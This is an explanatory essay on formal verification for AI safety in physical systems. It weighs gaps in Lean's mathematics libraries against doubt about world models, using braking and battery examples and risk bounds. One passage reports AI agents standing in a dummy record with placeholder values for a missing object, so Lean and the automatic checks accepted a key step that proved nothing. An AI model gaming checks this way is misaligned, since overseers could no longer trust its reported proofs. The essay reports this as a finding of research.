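# Is missing formal mathematics the main obstacle to safety proofs about AI in the physical world?

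## World models, proof libraries and what "binding constraint" means here

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on software and computer chips, which are already close to being mathematical objects. Some AI researchers now want to extend it to AI systems that act in the physical world, such as programs that drive cars or screen orders for synthetic DNA. A proof about the program alone is not enough for these systems, because the harm happens in traffic or in somebody's body. The proof also needs a mathematical description of the program's surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether the main obstacle is missing mathematics or the difficulty of knowing if that description is right.

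### The three parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name and a common structure. In this framework, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if a world model, a specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It is a function that takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the system will observe. Because the output is a set, a modeller who does not know how likely a pedestrian is to step off the kerb can include every behaviour that seems possible without inventing odds. The proof then has to hold for each of those behaviours. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for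 people in particular, since they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

The specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the rule the AI uses to choose its actions. For a car, the number might be the probability of hitting someone within the next hour. The specification can only refer to things the world model represents, so a requirement about pedestrians needs a model that includes them.

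The verifier is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number for a particular policy. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through kinds of testing to levels 9 and 10, where the true probability of failure cannot exceed the verifier's figure. This proved bound, ε, holds relative to the world model. If the model assumes a dry road and the real road is wet, the real probability of failure may exceed ε. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest adding a runtime monitor, a program that compares observations with the world model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. The fallback also needs careful design, since a moving car's controller can't simply be switched off.

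### What a proof assistant checks and what a library supplies

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are the best known. A Lean user writes definitions and a theorem statement, then builds the proof using automated procedures called tactics. Each tactic produces a piece of proof in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks it. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

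This arrangement suits proofs by AI because the checking does not depend on trusting the prover. However, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the same statement. This process still relies on Lean's logic, the code of the kernel and the tool, the sandbox, and the theorem statement being free of human error.

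The last item is the important one for physical systems. Checking a theorem's proof doesn't settle what its statement means. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second stops within 18.75 metres if its brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. A proof assistant can check this down to the definition of a derivative. If wet leaves on the road halve the braking, the car needs 37.5 metres. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about braking no longer holds.

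Proofs in Lean rarely start from bare logic. Mathlib, the main shared library of machine-checked mathematics for Lean, supplies definitions and proved theorems that anyone can reuse. Lean's overview of Mathlib calls building formal proofs from scratch impractical and puts the library at nearly two million lines. AI contributors have begun to build on it.

The braking example needs only elementary calculus, but claims about probability need more. Suppose an engineer finds a function of the car's state that is never negative, equals at least 1 in any collision, and cannot rise on average as the car drives. The probability of ever colliding is then at most the function's starting value, so a starting value of 10⁻⁹ gives ε = 10⁻⁹. Such a function is a certificate, a mathematical object whose checkable properties imply the safety claim. To use it in Lean, the engineer needs formal definitions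 of a random process and of an average conditional on the past, along with the theorem that connects such averages to the chance of ever crossing a threshold. Citing these takes a line or two if the library has them, but if a definition is missing, the engineer cannot state the claim until someone builds it. Library coverage is how much of what a proof needs is already in the library.

### From general mathematics to a working machine

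A safety claim about a real car depends on a chain of steps from general mathematics to the car's behavior on the road. A proof assistant can check part of nearly every step, though how much it can check varies a good deal.

| Link | What a proof assistant can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| General mathematics to domain theory (calculus to the mechanics of braking) | Every deduction from the stated physical laws | Whether tyres and roads obey those laws |
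| Domain theory to world model (mechanics to this car in this city) | That the model's equations follow from the theory, within a proved margin of error | The measured values, and anything relevant that the modeller left out |
| World model to specification | That the requirement is well formed and refers to things in the model | Whether it captures what people mean by "safe" |
| Specification to proof | The whole proof | Only the soundness of the checker |
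| Proof to deployed system | That the software carries out the policy in the theorem, if someone has verified the software | Whether hardware, sensors and surroundings behave as the model has them |

seL4, the core of an operating system, is a well-documented example of the last link. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that reaches down to the C code and, on some processors, to the binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code fall outside the proof. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that other devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the system. The developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof. They also think further verification could in principle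 remove the assumptions about software, but it cannot remove the bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world, which people have to validate by other means.

Validation, in this sense, is checking a world model against observations of the real system. It guards against different mistakes from those that a proof assistant catches, and a decomposition from the study of catastrophic risk makes the division plain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the soundness of a risk estimate into three conditions: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). The probability that all three hold is

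P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C).

Proof assistants address the last factor. Ord and colleagues think it not unreasonable to put the chance of a slip in a simple calculation at one in a thousand. If slips are independent, a chain of a hundred such calculations has nearly a one-in-ten chance of containing at least one. Mechanical checking removes almost all of that risk. Formal mathematics can also help show that the model M follows from the theory T, but it cannot establish that the theory applies or that someone measured the friction correctly.

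### Adding up the risk

A theorem need not stake everything on a single world model. An engineer can prove it for a whole model class, a set of possible world models for all of which the theorem holds at once: every road friction between two limits, say. This leaves two ways for harm to occur. Reality may lie inside the class, and the car has the bad luck that the theorem allows for. Or reality may lie outside the class, where the theorem is silent. Write H for harm, A for the event that reality lies inside the class, and δ for model doubt, the probability that it lies outside. Then

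P(H) = P(H given A) × (1 − δ) + P(H given not A) × δ.

The theorem limits harm to ε for every member of the class, so P(H given A) is at most ε whichever member is the right one. Nothing limits P(H given not A) except that no probability exceeds 1. Putting in these two limits gives

P(H) ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ = ε + δ − εδ ≤ ε + δ.

Total risk is therefore at most the proved bound plus the model doubt.

Safety engineers reached the same expression in a different way. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked how sure an assessor must be of a claimed failure rate before anyone can rely on it. The claimed rate and the assessor's doubt about it must both be smaller than the target. If a protection system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands and the evidence supports a rate of one in 10,000, the assessor must still be 99.91% confident in that lower rate. For a target of one in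 100,000, the necessary confidence rises above 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

The bound may be too pessimistic, because a wrong model need not lead to an accident. If harm has only probability q when reality lies outside the class, the second term shrinks from δ to qδ. But this smaller term can still be much larger than the risk calculated from the model. Ord and colleagues start with a report's estimate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. They suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

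Doubt about the world model also grows with time. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, so a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. If η is one in a million, δ reaches almost 1% after 10,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in about 17 minutes.

ε comes out of a proof, whereas δ is a degree of belief, and no instrument gives a reading of it. How to put defensible numbers on this kind of confidence is still a subject of research, most recently in Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

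### Which obstacle binds

The phrase "binding constraint" comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued that governments of poor countries should look for the few obstacles whose removal would raise growth the most, rather than work through long lists of reforms. The largest distortion may not be among them. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do next to nothing for growth if firms see little worth investing in, because a shortage of savings was not what held the economy back. For safety proofs, the binding constraint is the obstacle whose easing would improve the result most, while easing the others would change little. A large gap in a mathematical library may or may not be that obstacle.

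If a team has a theorem with ε = 10⁻⁹ and a model doubt of δ = 10⁻² (one in a hundred), the bound on total risk is 0.01000000099. Improving the proof a thousandfold lowers the bound by about one part in ten million, which makes no practical difference. Halving the model doubt by measuring more roads nearly halves the bound, so model doubt is the binding constraint in this case.

In the other case, the team has an excellent world model, with δ at one in a million, but no proof. The only limit it can put on the probability of harm inside the model class is the trivial one, ε = 1. The formula then gives 1 + δ − δ = 1 whatever the value of δ, so further measurement cannot lower this limit. Test drives could still yield an estimate of the accident rate, but it would hold only while conditions stay like those of the tests.

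A missing proof does not always mean that mathematics is to blame. The library may lack the theorems, but the proof may also be too long for anyone to complete, or nobody may have managed to write the specification. The binding constraint can also change over time. Once the team in the second case has its theorem, its main obstacle may be doubt about the model.

One view is that gaps in libraries of machine-checked mathematics are the main obstacle to safety proofs about the physical world, so filling them would do more for assurance than anything else. The opposing view is that the hard part is finding out whether the world model matches reality, so richer libraries would add little. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) lean towards the first view in *Provably Safe AI* when they call for a formal model of mechanical engineering, much of whose practice is missing from the formal libraries. Dickson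 (2024) takes the second in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, accurate enough models and starting data would be very hard to get.

The answer also depends on the goal. If a funder counts completed proofs, δ doesn't affect the total, because a theorem about a badly measured road still counts. If the aim is to reduce real risk, a proof does nothing by itself. It helps when it leads engineers to change a dangerous design or to keep the car off roads that the theorem does not cover. A friction test on wet leaves can prompt similar decisions without a theorem. Missing mathematics could therefore be the binding constraint on producing proofs without being the binding constraint on reducing accidents.

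## The case that missing formal mathematics is the main obstacle

The case for missing mathematics as the main obstacle starts with definitions. A mathematician can mention Brownian motion to colleagues without defining it, but a Lean user has to find a definition in the library or write one before stating any theorem about it. Measuring the real system more carefully does not supply that definition.

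People who formalise mathematics regularly run into missing formal mathematics. *MathAdv* (2026), a set of test problems for AI provers, gives the example of problems about curved spaces that nobody could yet state or prove in Lean, because Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, lacked the specialised definitions and supporting theorems. A missing definition stops a safety proof about a machine in the same way, although such proofs need different mathematics.

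### What the proponents ask for

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that dangerous machines should act only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would contain tamper-resistant hardware that checks such a proof before each run. They call this a provable contract. The software would be proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it does what its specification requires. A powerful and untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because people only need to trust the specification and the checker. The checker can be very small. The one for Metamath, an older proof system, takes about 300 lines of Python.

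Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. In 2023 they thought the last two were the hard ones. Mathematical libraries matter more once the proposal moves from software to physical devices. Tegmark and Omohundro want precise formal models of hardware designs, of what an adversary can do, and of which outcomes are acceptable. Their challenge problems include a method for proving that programs which use randomness keep the probability of a bad outcome below a set limit, and a framework for hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". They also suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists use, with a proved limit on the error. For instance, an engineer treats a steel beam as a smooth elastic solid rather than a collection of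 atoms, and the formal version would state how much the two descriptions can differ.

*Provably Safe AI* turns this into a list of fourteen projects. Goldhaber and Omohundro want each engineering discipline codified and grounded in fundamental physics, so that engineers can prove properties of their designs. Another project would build a formal model of mechanical engineering that covers everything today's engineers use in their designs. Others would make work easier to share: translators between proof languages, a library of machine-learning methods with proved bounds on their behaviour, and a library of safety specifications that different projects can combine. In the comments, Omohundro adds that the engineering models must also describe how their assumptions can fail. For example, mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but someone can invalidate those models by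 tampering with the beams' manufacture.

The list includes a small test case, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptical commenter, bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would design, verify and manufacture one by the end of 2026. The supporter who accepted the bet later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the six months after the bet. This is poor evidence about whether missing libraries are the obstacle, since nobody got far enough to find out what was missing.

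None of these documents claims that gaps in formal mathematics libraries are the main obstacle. Omohundro said in the comments that the projects should happen and that he saw no huge barriers to them. Elsewhere he calls formal modelling in tools like Lean the only practical way to be sure that infrastructure is safe against AI attacks. On that view, such models are necessary, but it doesn't follow which obstacle to building them is the largest. ARIA, a British research funding agency, offered money for new mathematical representations and formal semantics for world models in its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), so it also treated this work as needed and unfinished. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues call library coverage a particularly stubborn "bottleneck", but they are writing about formal mathematics in general and don't discuss machines or safety.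 The full claim combines the safety researchers' stated needs with the mathematicians' account of what slows their work.

### A battery reserve

A small example shows how quickly the need for mathematics grows. A program manages a hospital's emergency battery, which starts with 10 units of charge. At each step the charge rises by one unit with probability 2/3 or falls by one with probability 1/3, independently of earlier steps. Harm means the charge reaches 0. The model sets no upper limit on charge, because a battery with a fixed capacity and the same odds would eventually run flat.

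The certificate is V(m) = 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the present charge. It is close to 0 when the battery is well charged and equals 1 when the battery is empty. Its average value after the next step is

(2/3) × 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) × 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ᵐ × (1/3 + 2/3) = 2⁻ᵐ.

So the average value of V stays the same from step to step. Losses are half as likely as gains, but each loss raises V by twice as much as a gain lowers it, and the two effects cancel.

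Now freeze the battery at 0 whenever it gets there. The average of V over all possible runs is still 2⁻¹⁰ after any number of steps, because a frozen run keeps its value. V is never negative, and it equals 1 on every run that has reached 0. Its average is therefore at least the probability of having reached 0 so far, which gives

P(reaching 0 within n steps) ≤ 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the same bound holds for the probability of ever reaching 0. The bound is exact in this model because, on runs where the charge never reaches 0, it grows without limit and V tends to 0.

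This proof is easy to formalise. For any fixed number of steps there are finitely many possible runs, so the averages are finite sums. The only other thing the proof needs is a simple fact about limits.

### The same battery in continuous time

Real charge does not move in whole units at fixed moments. A more natural model is the equation

dM = μ dt + σ dW.

Here M is the charge, μ > 0 is its average gain per unit of time, and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any interval is independent of the past and follows a bell curve with variance equal to the interval's length.

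The certificate becomes V(m) = exp(−2μm/σ²). The average of V changes at the rate μV′ + ½σ²V″, by Itô's formula. Since V′ = −(2μ/σ²)V and V″ = (4μ²/σ⁴)V, the two terms are −(2μ²/σ²)V and +(2μ²/σ²)V, which cancel, so the average stays constant. V again equals 1 when the battery is empty, so the risk of ever running flat from a starting charge m is exp(−2μm/σ²).

If the continuous model has the same average gain and variance per step as the discrete one, μ = 1/3 and σ² = 8/9, the risk starting from 10 units is exp(−7.5), or about 0.00055, a little over half the discrete figure. Both figures are right for their own models, but someone who uses the continuous formula for a battery whose charge changes in steps understates the risk by more than 40%. A proved limit on the error of the approximation, of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want, would guard against this.

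The calculation takes a few lines on paper, but a proof assistant needs the following before anyone can use it to state and prove the result for equations of this type.

| Item | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Filtration | A record of what has happened by each moment, which gives "average conditional on the past" a meaning |
| Brownian motion | The random path W, with a proof that such a path exists |
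| Itô integral | A meaning for σ dW, since Brownian paths are too jagged for ordinary calculus |
| Itô's formula | The rate at which the average of V changes, including the extra term ½σ²V″ |
| Existence and uniqueness of solutions | Proof that the equation describes exactly one process |
| Maximal inequality | The step from "V does not rise on average" to "V rarely reaches 1 at any time" |

Each of these has prerequisites of its own. When Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues began the work in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), Mathlib had a solid theory of measure but lacked bell-curve distributions in several dimensions. The properties of Brownian motion are fairly short to write down, and they spent most of their effort constructing a process that has them. They first had to prove that a consistent description of a process at every finite set of times determines a probability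 law for the whole process. Then they needed enough theory of bell-curve distributions to show that Brownian motion's description is consistent, and a further theorem to obtain continuous paths. Continuity matters for the battery because a proof that covers only separate moments would miss a path that touches zero between two of them.

*A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) builds on that work in roughly 7,900 lines of Lean. It first defines the Itô integral for quantities that change at only finitely many times, where the integral is a plain sum, then shows that these approximate all the others closely enough to extend the definition. Itô's formula comes next because it contains the integral. To Coelho's knowledge, no proof assistant had a formalization of either before June 2026.

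Coelho's version of Itô's formula still does not quite cover the battery, because it requires functions with bounded derivatives and exp(−2μm/σ²) grows without limit as m becomes negative. The battery must run flat before m can fall below zero, so the usual remedy is to stop the process at the edge of a safe region and apply the formula inside it. Coelho leaves that construction for later work. A library can therefore contain a theorem but lack the version that an engineer needs.

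If μ and σ are constant, the charge at time t is m + μt + σW, and the average of V follows from properties of the bell curve, without the Itô integral or a general existence theorem. This shortcut fails when the average gain depends on the charge or the temperature, as it does in most real batteries. We then have to prove that the equation has a solution, because if it has none, the theorem "every solution of this equation is safe" is vacuously true and doesn't establish that the battery is safe.

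### Fluids, heat and switches

Many physical systems also involve quantities that vary across space. In the forum thread *Physics in Lean* (2024), Tyler Josephson, whose group formalises chemistry, asked whether Lean users could state Fick's law of diffusion or the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Tomas Skrivan, who develops a scientific computing library for Lean, replied with a short file that defined partial derivatives, divergence and curl using Mathlib, then stated the Navier–Stokes equations, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and two others. The argument that nobody can even state the problem therefore doesn't hold for many basic equations of physics. Skrivan also expected that checking a proposed solution, or proving that some quantity is conserved, would not be difficult in principle.

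Proving that solutions exist takes more advanced mathematics. For example, a proof that no point in a battery pack ever gets hot enough to catch fire would use the heat equation, with conditions describing how heat escapes through the casing. Where two materials meet, conductivity jumps and the temperature has no ordinary second derivative, so the equation needs a weaker notion of solution. Mathematicians define one using Sobolev spaces, which are collections of functions whose derivatives exist in an averaged sense. Proving that the temperature stays below the limit then requires a comparison theorem, which bounds it by the temperature of a simpler system known to be hotter. If the engineer relies on a computer simulation, the proof must also bound the difference between the values computed on the simulation's grid and the equation's solution. If the pack uses liquid coolant, the model must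 also include the coolant's velocity and pressure and the heat carried by its flow.

Other systems mix continuous change with sudden switches. While a charger is on, the charge follows one equation. When the charge reaches a threshold, the charger turns off and the charge follows another. A formal definition has to cover when a switch may happen, what it changes, and whether infinitely many switches can occur in a finite time. An idealised bouncing ball makes infinitely many ever smaller bounces within a few seconds, so a proof that goes bounce by bounce cannot cover what happens afterwards. A certificate for such a system must not rise on average under either equation or across a switch. If the charge is random, the switch happens at a random time, and the proof needs the strong Markov property, a theorem that the process starts afresh from that time. Degenne and colleagues left this theorem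 for future work.

No single project needs all of this mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and how people use the system. For example, a team concerned only with the charge can leave the coolant out of its model.

### What a shared library saves

If each team had to formalize Brownian motion for itself, few would reach a safety claim. Coelho could start from the work of Degenne and colleagues, and a later team can start from Coelho's. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that turns mathematics research papers into Lean proofs, documents this kind of reuse more exactly. After the system finished one theorem in number theory, with 59 definitions and proved statements, the researchers gave it two more theorems from the same paper. The agents reused all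 59 unchanged and added 145 new ones. Nobody ran the later theorems from scratch for comparison, so it is unknown how much work the reuse saved.

In the same project, one proof took about 62 lines in the paper and some 84 separate pieces in Lean. The words "an induction gives" became 22 pieces, which constructed a probability space and a measure of how often a random process visits each state. According to *LeanMarathon*, most of the expansion came where the paper relied on standard probability and analysis, rather than in the paper's carefully written number theory. Safety proofs about random systems also use a lot of standard probability and analysis, so they are likely to expand in the same way.

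A gap also makes proofs harder for AI provers to find. Liu and colleagues explain that a prover can cite an available lemma in one step but must reconstruct a missing one, which enlarges the search, uses up the model's limited context, and makes the attempt more likely to fail. They cite Terence Tao's experience of formalising a theorem in combinatorics, where the interesting mathematics was comparatively easy and the "technical obvious steps" took longest, especially those about independent random variables.

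In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 university and competition physics problems in Lean and tested eight AI models on them, with and without a small library of units and physical laws. On average, the library raised the share of problems solved by 11.75 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 7.5% to 39.5%, while three models built specially for proving theorems gained only 3 to 3.5 points. Some of the improvement probably came from telling the models what the terms meant, since the problems use the library's own types for quantities such as length and speed. Even with the library, the three large general models solved none of the hardest problems. The models date from 2025, and the size of the gain may be quite different now.

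It is less clear whether AI agents can build good shared libraries as well as use them. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well models construct missing theory, but it gives each problem a separate workspace. It leaves to future work a test of whether agents can notice that several problems lack the same theory, build it once and reuse it across them.

Missing mathematics may also push people towards models that are too simple. An engineer without a theory of continuous random processes can still prove a result about a battery whose charge changes in whole units, and may be tempted to publish that result. Benchmark builders face a similar pressure, since *AutoformBench* could only include problems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions. Nobody has measured how often safety engineers simplify a model for this reason, so the argument is plausible but not well supported.

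A more worrying example comes from *LeanMarathon*, in which AI agents tried to prove a recent result in geometry that depends on deep algebraic number theory, almost none of which was in Mathlib. The rules forbade assuming any theorem without proof, so the agents represented a number field, the central object, as a dummy record with placeholder values. Lean accepted the file and the automatic checks passed, although the key step proved nothing real. The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have. The same system had proved all seven of its other target theorems for about $1,070 in computing costs. One failure on a different and deeper problem can't show how much the gap in the library mattered, but it is what one would expect if AI could now find proofs easily but still struggled to build missing theory.

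### Assuming the missing theorems

Lean lets a user declare a statement as an axiom and build on it without proving it. An engineer could declare Itô's formula as an axiom, cite a textbook and start on the proof about the battery. If this is good enough, a gap in the library is much less of an obstacle.

Taking a missing result as an axiom saves work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that does this when formalising research papers, provided the paper properly cites the complex result it needs. Without a proper citation, the system keeps trying to reconstruct the missing content, which makes the task substantially harder. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) also argues against waiting until the library infrastructure is complete, on the grounds that AI can already formalise many hard papers and that doing so gives people a stronger reason to build the infrastructure.

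Assuming a theorem instead of proving it saves less work when the definitions it relies on are also missing. Itô's formula contains the Itô integral, so an engineer who wants to assume the formula must either define the integral first or declare an unspecified object and assume that it has the right properties. Lean accepts a file that takes the second approach, but if no object has all those properties, the assumptions contradict one another.

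A contradiction is the main danger, because anything can be proved from one, including that the battery never runs flat. It can come from a mistake in the literature or a mistake in copying. *Beyond the Library* formalised one published paper and found counterexamples to a lemma as stated. The paper's main theorem may still be true, but anyone who had assumed that lemma as an axiom could have proved anything. In one *LeanMarathon* run, an agent trying to prove a badly transcribed estimate found that it implied 1 ≤ 0. If the estimate had been assumed as an axiom, the error would have stayed hidden.

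Some transcription errors are harder to see. By convention, Mathlib gives an infinite sum of real numbers the value 0 if it does not converge. In another run described in *LeanMarathon*, the formal version of a bound on a sum held even when the sum diverged, until the system added the missing condition. A mathematician reading the same formula automatically assumes convergence, so someone who copies a textbook theorem into Lean as an axiom can easily leave out such a condition.

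These risks are manageable if people can see them. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Coelho's project automatically rejects any proof that adds to Lean's standard ones. For a theorem as old and well tested as Itô's formula, the mathematics is almost certainly right. The remaining risk is an error in transcription, which a few experts could check for in far less time than a full formal proof would take. The case that missing mathematics is the main obstacle is therefore considerably weaker where the library has the definitions and lacks only proofs. Somebody still has to build any missing definitions, as was true for the Itô integral until 2026.

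## What formal libraries now contain and how quickly AI is filling the gaps

Missing mathematics can be the main obstacle only if formal libraries lack what safety proofs need and the gaps are slow to fill. A few years ago, Lean's users would have said both were true. Much has changed since then, largely because AI can now write large amounts of formal mathematics.

### The gaps in 2023 and 2024

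In *Hamiltonian Mechanics*, a thread on Lean's forum, Csillag (2023), a student of mathematical physics, asked whether Mathlib had the basics of differential equations. The mathematician Patrick Massot replied that for ordinary differential equations, which describe how something changes over time, it had the fundamental theorem that a solution exists and is unique, but not much more. For partial differential equations, which describe quantities that also vary across space, such as the temperature inside a battery pack, it had "nothing basically". Massot thought algebraic geometers were heavily over-represented among Lean users, and Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician, explained that Lean's flagship projects had attracted them. The gaps therefore had as much to do with who volunteered as with how hard the mathematics was. When Joseph (2024) asked a similar question in *Formalization of PDEs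 in Lean?*, Buzzard joked that the community mainly had a long series of threads asking what it had on differential equations.

*What's missing in Mathlib?* (Kudryashov, 2024) gave a detailed list of gaps. Mathlib lacked Peano's theorem, which guarantees that an ordinary differential equation has a solution under weaker conditions than the theorem Massot mentioned. The weaker conditions are needed for a tank draining through a hole, because the water level falls at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, and the usual theorem does not apply when the depth reaches zero. Mathlib also lacked the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem, a basic existence result for partial differential equations, and the stable manifold theorem, which describes how a system moves near an equilibrium. Volunteers were slow to fill such gaps. By Kudryashov's dates, the uniqueness theorem for ordinary differential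 equations reached Mathlib in January 2020 and the existence theorem in November 2021.

Safety proofs can be less held back than a long list of missing theorems suggests. To show that a certificate V never rises along any solution of an ordinary differential equation, an engineer can compute the derivative of V along the solution, check that it is never positive, and cite the mean value theorem. She needs nothing from Kudryashov's list. Mathlib had enough for many certificates even when Massot was describing how little there was, as long as nothing in the model was random or varied across space.

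### Mathlib in 2026

*Lean for PDEs* (Degenne and Rothgang, 2025) still answered "No" to whether Mathlib had any given technique for partial differential equations, although the library probably had all the calculus needed to state one. It had no Sobolev spaces, Brownian motion or stochastic integrals. At the time, Mathlib contained 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions. By August 2026 it had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated (Rothgang, *Introduction to Mathlib*, 2026).

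Both talks include a quiz about which of about two dozen well-known theorems anyone has formalised, in Lean or elsewhere. In 2025 five were still unformalised, including Cauchy–Kovalevskaya. By August 2026 only three remained, none of which a safety engineer is likely to need: Fermat's Last Theorem and two results about maps of a circle.

However, a library's size is a poor guide to its coverage. In May 2026, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, by Rammal, Patel and colleagues, still counted partial differential equations and differential geometry among Mathlib's large gaps. In August, Rothgang listed Brownian motion and stochastic integrals as a project that uses Mathlib, rather than as part of the library.

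Other Lean projects contain more and more of the missing material. For example, *Lean Formalization of PDE Topics* contains the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads through a uniform material with no edges. A battery pack has edges and several materials, so it needs more than this. Rammal and colleagues also cite a 2026 formalisation by Scott Armstrong and Julia Kempe of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, which shows that solutions of certain equations stay continuous even if the coefficients jump, as conductivity does where two materials meet. Formal tools for computer simulation are further behind. SciLean is a Lean library for scientific computing, including solving differential equations, and its developers describe it as a proof of concept.

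### Random processes

The largest change is in random processes. formal-mathfin is a Lean library of mathematical finance that Raphael Coelho maintains. Finance and safety engineering share a good deal of mathematics. For example, a fluctuating share price and a fluctuating battery charge can obey similar equations. The library records 804 results from the literature. Of these, 766 have full proofs, 18 restate theorems from Mathlib or the Brownian motion project, and 20 are "reduced cores", which prove less than their names suggest. The documentation gives the number of reduced cores as 19 in one place, but the itemised list and the total both support 20.

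Many of the 804 entries are formulas for options, bonds and portfolios, which are of little use for proofs about machines. The underlying theory is more useful, and includes Itô's formula, Girsanov's theorem and results on stochastic differential equations. Girsanov's theorem shows how to reweight the probabilities of random paths so that a process with a steady drift behaves like one without drift.

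This library fills one of the gaps in the battery example. The certificate V(m) = exp(−2μm/σ²) grew too fast for the version of Itô's formula in Coelho's earlier paper, which left the problem for later work. The version in formal-mathfin has no growth condition. It implies that V is a local martingale, which roughly means that its average stays constant if we stop the process before V becomes too large. The rest takes a few standard steps. If we freeze the battery when it runs flat, the charge never goes below 0, so V never exceeds 1 and its average stays constant without any further condition. The bound on the risk of running flat then follows as before.

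The library is less complete when the average gain depends on the charge, because the equation must then be proved to have a solution. formal-mathfin contains an existence proof for coefficients that do not change too steeply. However, its solution belongs to a space where two processes count as the same if they differ only at isolated moments, and the library does not yet contain a proof that the solution has continuous paths. The battery proof needs continuity to apply this version of Itô's formula and to rule out the charge touching zero between two moments. The library also lacks a proof of pathwise uniqueness, which means that two solutions driven by the same random path always agree. This second gap matters less for safety, since a certificate can cover every solution at once.

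Some of the other limits would affect engineers sooner. The library's version of Itô's formula allows only one source of randomness. If the battery's charge and temperature fluctuate independently, the engineer needs the two-dimensional formula, but that entry is a reduced core, meaning that it assumes a structure that already contains the textbook conclusion. Ten other entries do the same, including the general form of Girsanov's theorem and five theorems about Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. Someone who searched the library by theorem name would therefore overestimate what it covers, though the library is still sound because anyone who uses one of these entries must supply the missing proof. The library also has theorems about processes with sudden jumps, such as a cell failing, but it assumes the basic properties of these processes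 and constructs an example only for the case without jumps.

### Physics libraries

A safety proof about a machine also needs physics. Physlib is a community library for Lean that began as HepLean, a high-energy physics project. Its rules limit it to mainstream physics and call for a physical explanation of each definition, but contributors may start from different sets of axioms. A second tier, PhyslibAlpha, has lower review standards to make contributing easier. Formalising physics can expose mistakes in published work. According to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, Joseph Tooby-Smith found one in 2026 while formalising a stability result about a model with two Higgs fields. The mistake was in the reasoning from the model, which a proof assistant can check.

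The PhysLib in Lean4Physics is a separate project with almost the same name. Li and colleagues built it from the seven basic units of measurement, rules for calculating with them, and theorems for six branches of physics. They worked out only mechanics in detail, and half of the 200 test problems are also about mechanics. The final version of the paper reports that adding the library to an AI model's context raised scores by 11.90% on average, slightly more than in the first version.

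The test problems are far from engineering. In one, an object's position is 3t² − 2t metres after t seconds, and the problem statement includes the assumption that its acceleration is constant. The model has to prove that the acceleration is 6 metres per second squared and the starting velocity is −2 metres per second. All the physics is in the assumptions, and the proof is algebra. The higher scores therefore show that a library helps AI reason from given laws, but not that anyone can now write down the laws for a particular brake.

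A library of engineering models would need much more. A brake model has to cover how much grip the pads lose when hot, how much they vary between batches, how late the speed sensor reports, and what happens when a hydraulic line leaks. Physlib could supply the laws of motion and heat that such a model uses, but the range of grip for a given pad has to come from tests.

### Older systems with better coverage of control

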